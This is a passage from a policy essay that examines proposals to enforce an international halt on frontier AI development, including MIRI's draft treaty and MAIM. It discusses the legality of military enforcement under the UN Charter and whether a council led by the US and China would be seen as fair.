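|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A rival thinks the risk is unacceptable | The attacker | No formal review |
| Yudkowsky's ban | Forbidden training or an unapproved data centre | Countries in the agreement | Not specified |
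| MIRI's draft treaty | Credible evidence of forbidden AI work | Any member | Review by a council |
| Buchanan and Keohane's scheme | Evidence of a grave future danger | The Security Council or a coalition of democracies | Impartial review and penalties |

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a coordinated halt with other ways of governing AI. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high if states rely on threats of sabotage or if the United States seeks control alone. Both work for MIRI, which favours a halt, and the ratings are their own judgement. If enforcing a halt required bombing, the risk of war could be higher than they expect.

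#### Would the attacks be lawful?

The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that self-defence against superintelligence may have to begin early. That stretches the article well beyond the *Caroline* standard. A new treaty cannot simply override the Charter either, because under Article 103 members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under other treaties.

The argument is stronger against a treaty member, which would have agreed in advance to the limits and how others might enforce them. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper by Buchanan and Keohane, examines arrangements that would supplement the Security Council. Advance consent of this kind seems fairer than an ultimatum, but the draft treaty also allows attacks on countries that never joined. A member could leave after a year's notice, but only by giving up or disabling its large clusters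 of AI chips, and the others could still attack it if it resumed forbidden work. For countries outside the treaty, enforcement would be much like MAIM's unilateral threats, except that more countries would make them.

#### Do equal rules remove the suspicion?

The treaty that Scher and colleagues describe would remove much of the fear between the United States and China that the other is developing AI recklessly, because both would have to stop and each could run its own checks on the other. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, which no government seeking dominance would want to do. They also admit that neither country currently has the political will to sign it.

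Even if a treaty set the same limits for every country, those with the best models and the most chips when it began would keep much of their advantage, because countries could go on using the AI systems they already had. Poorer countries that had hoped to catch up might suspect that the leaders were citing the danger to protect their lead.

They would have more reason for suspicion when they saw who enforced the rules. The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could add others later. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. The Council would also review every attack. If the United States bombed a data centre in India, India would have no vote, and the Council apparently could not rule against the attack unless the United States agreed.

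India made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. India refused to sign it, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". MIRI's draft is fairer in one important way, since its enforcers would have to obey the same limits on training as everyone else. But a state that obeyed the limits itself could still exaggerate the evidence against a country it disliked.

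Barring an attacker from voting on its own attack would help, as would giving Council seats to countries with no large AI projects. But Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the treaty serves their security and economic interests, and the United States and China might refuse a treaty that lets others judge them. Without these changes, the rest of the world would have to trust the two countries it has most reason to suspect of wanting dominance.
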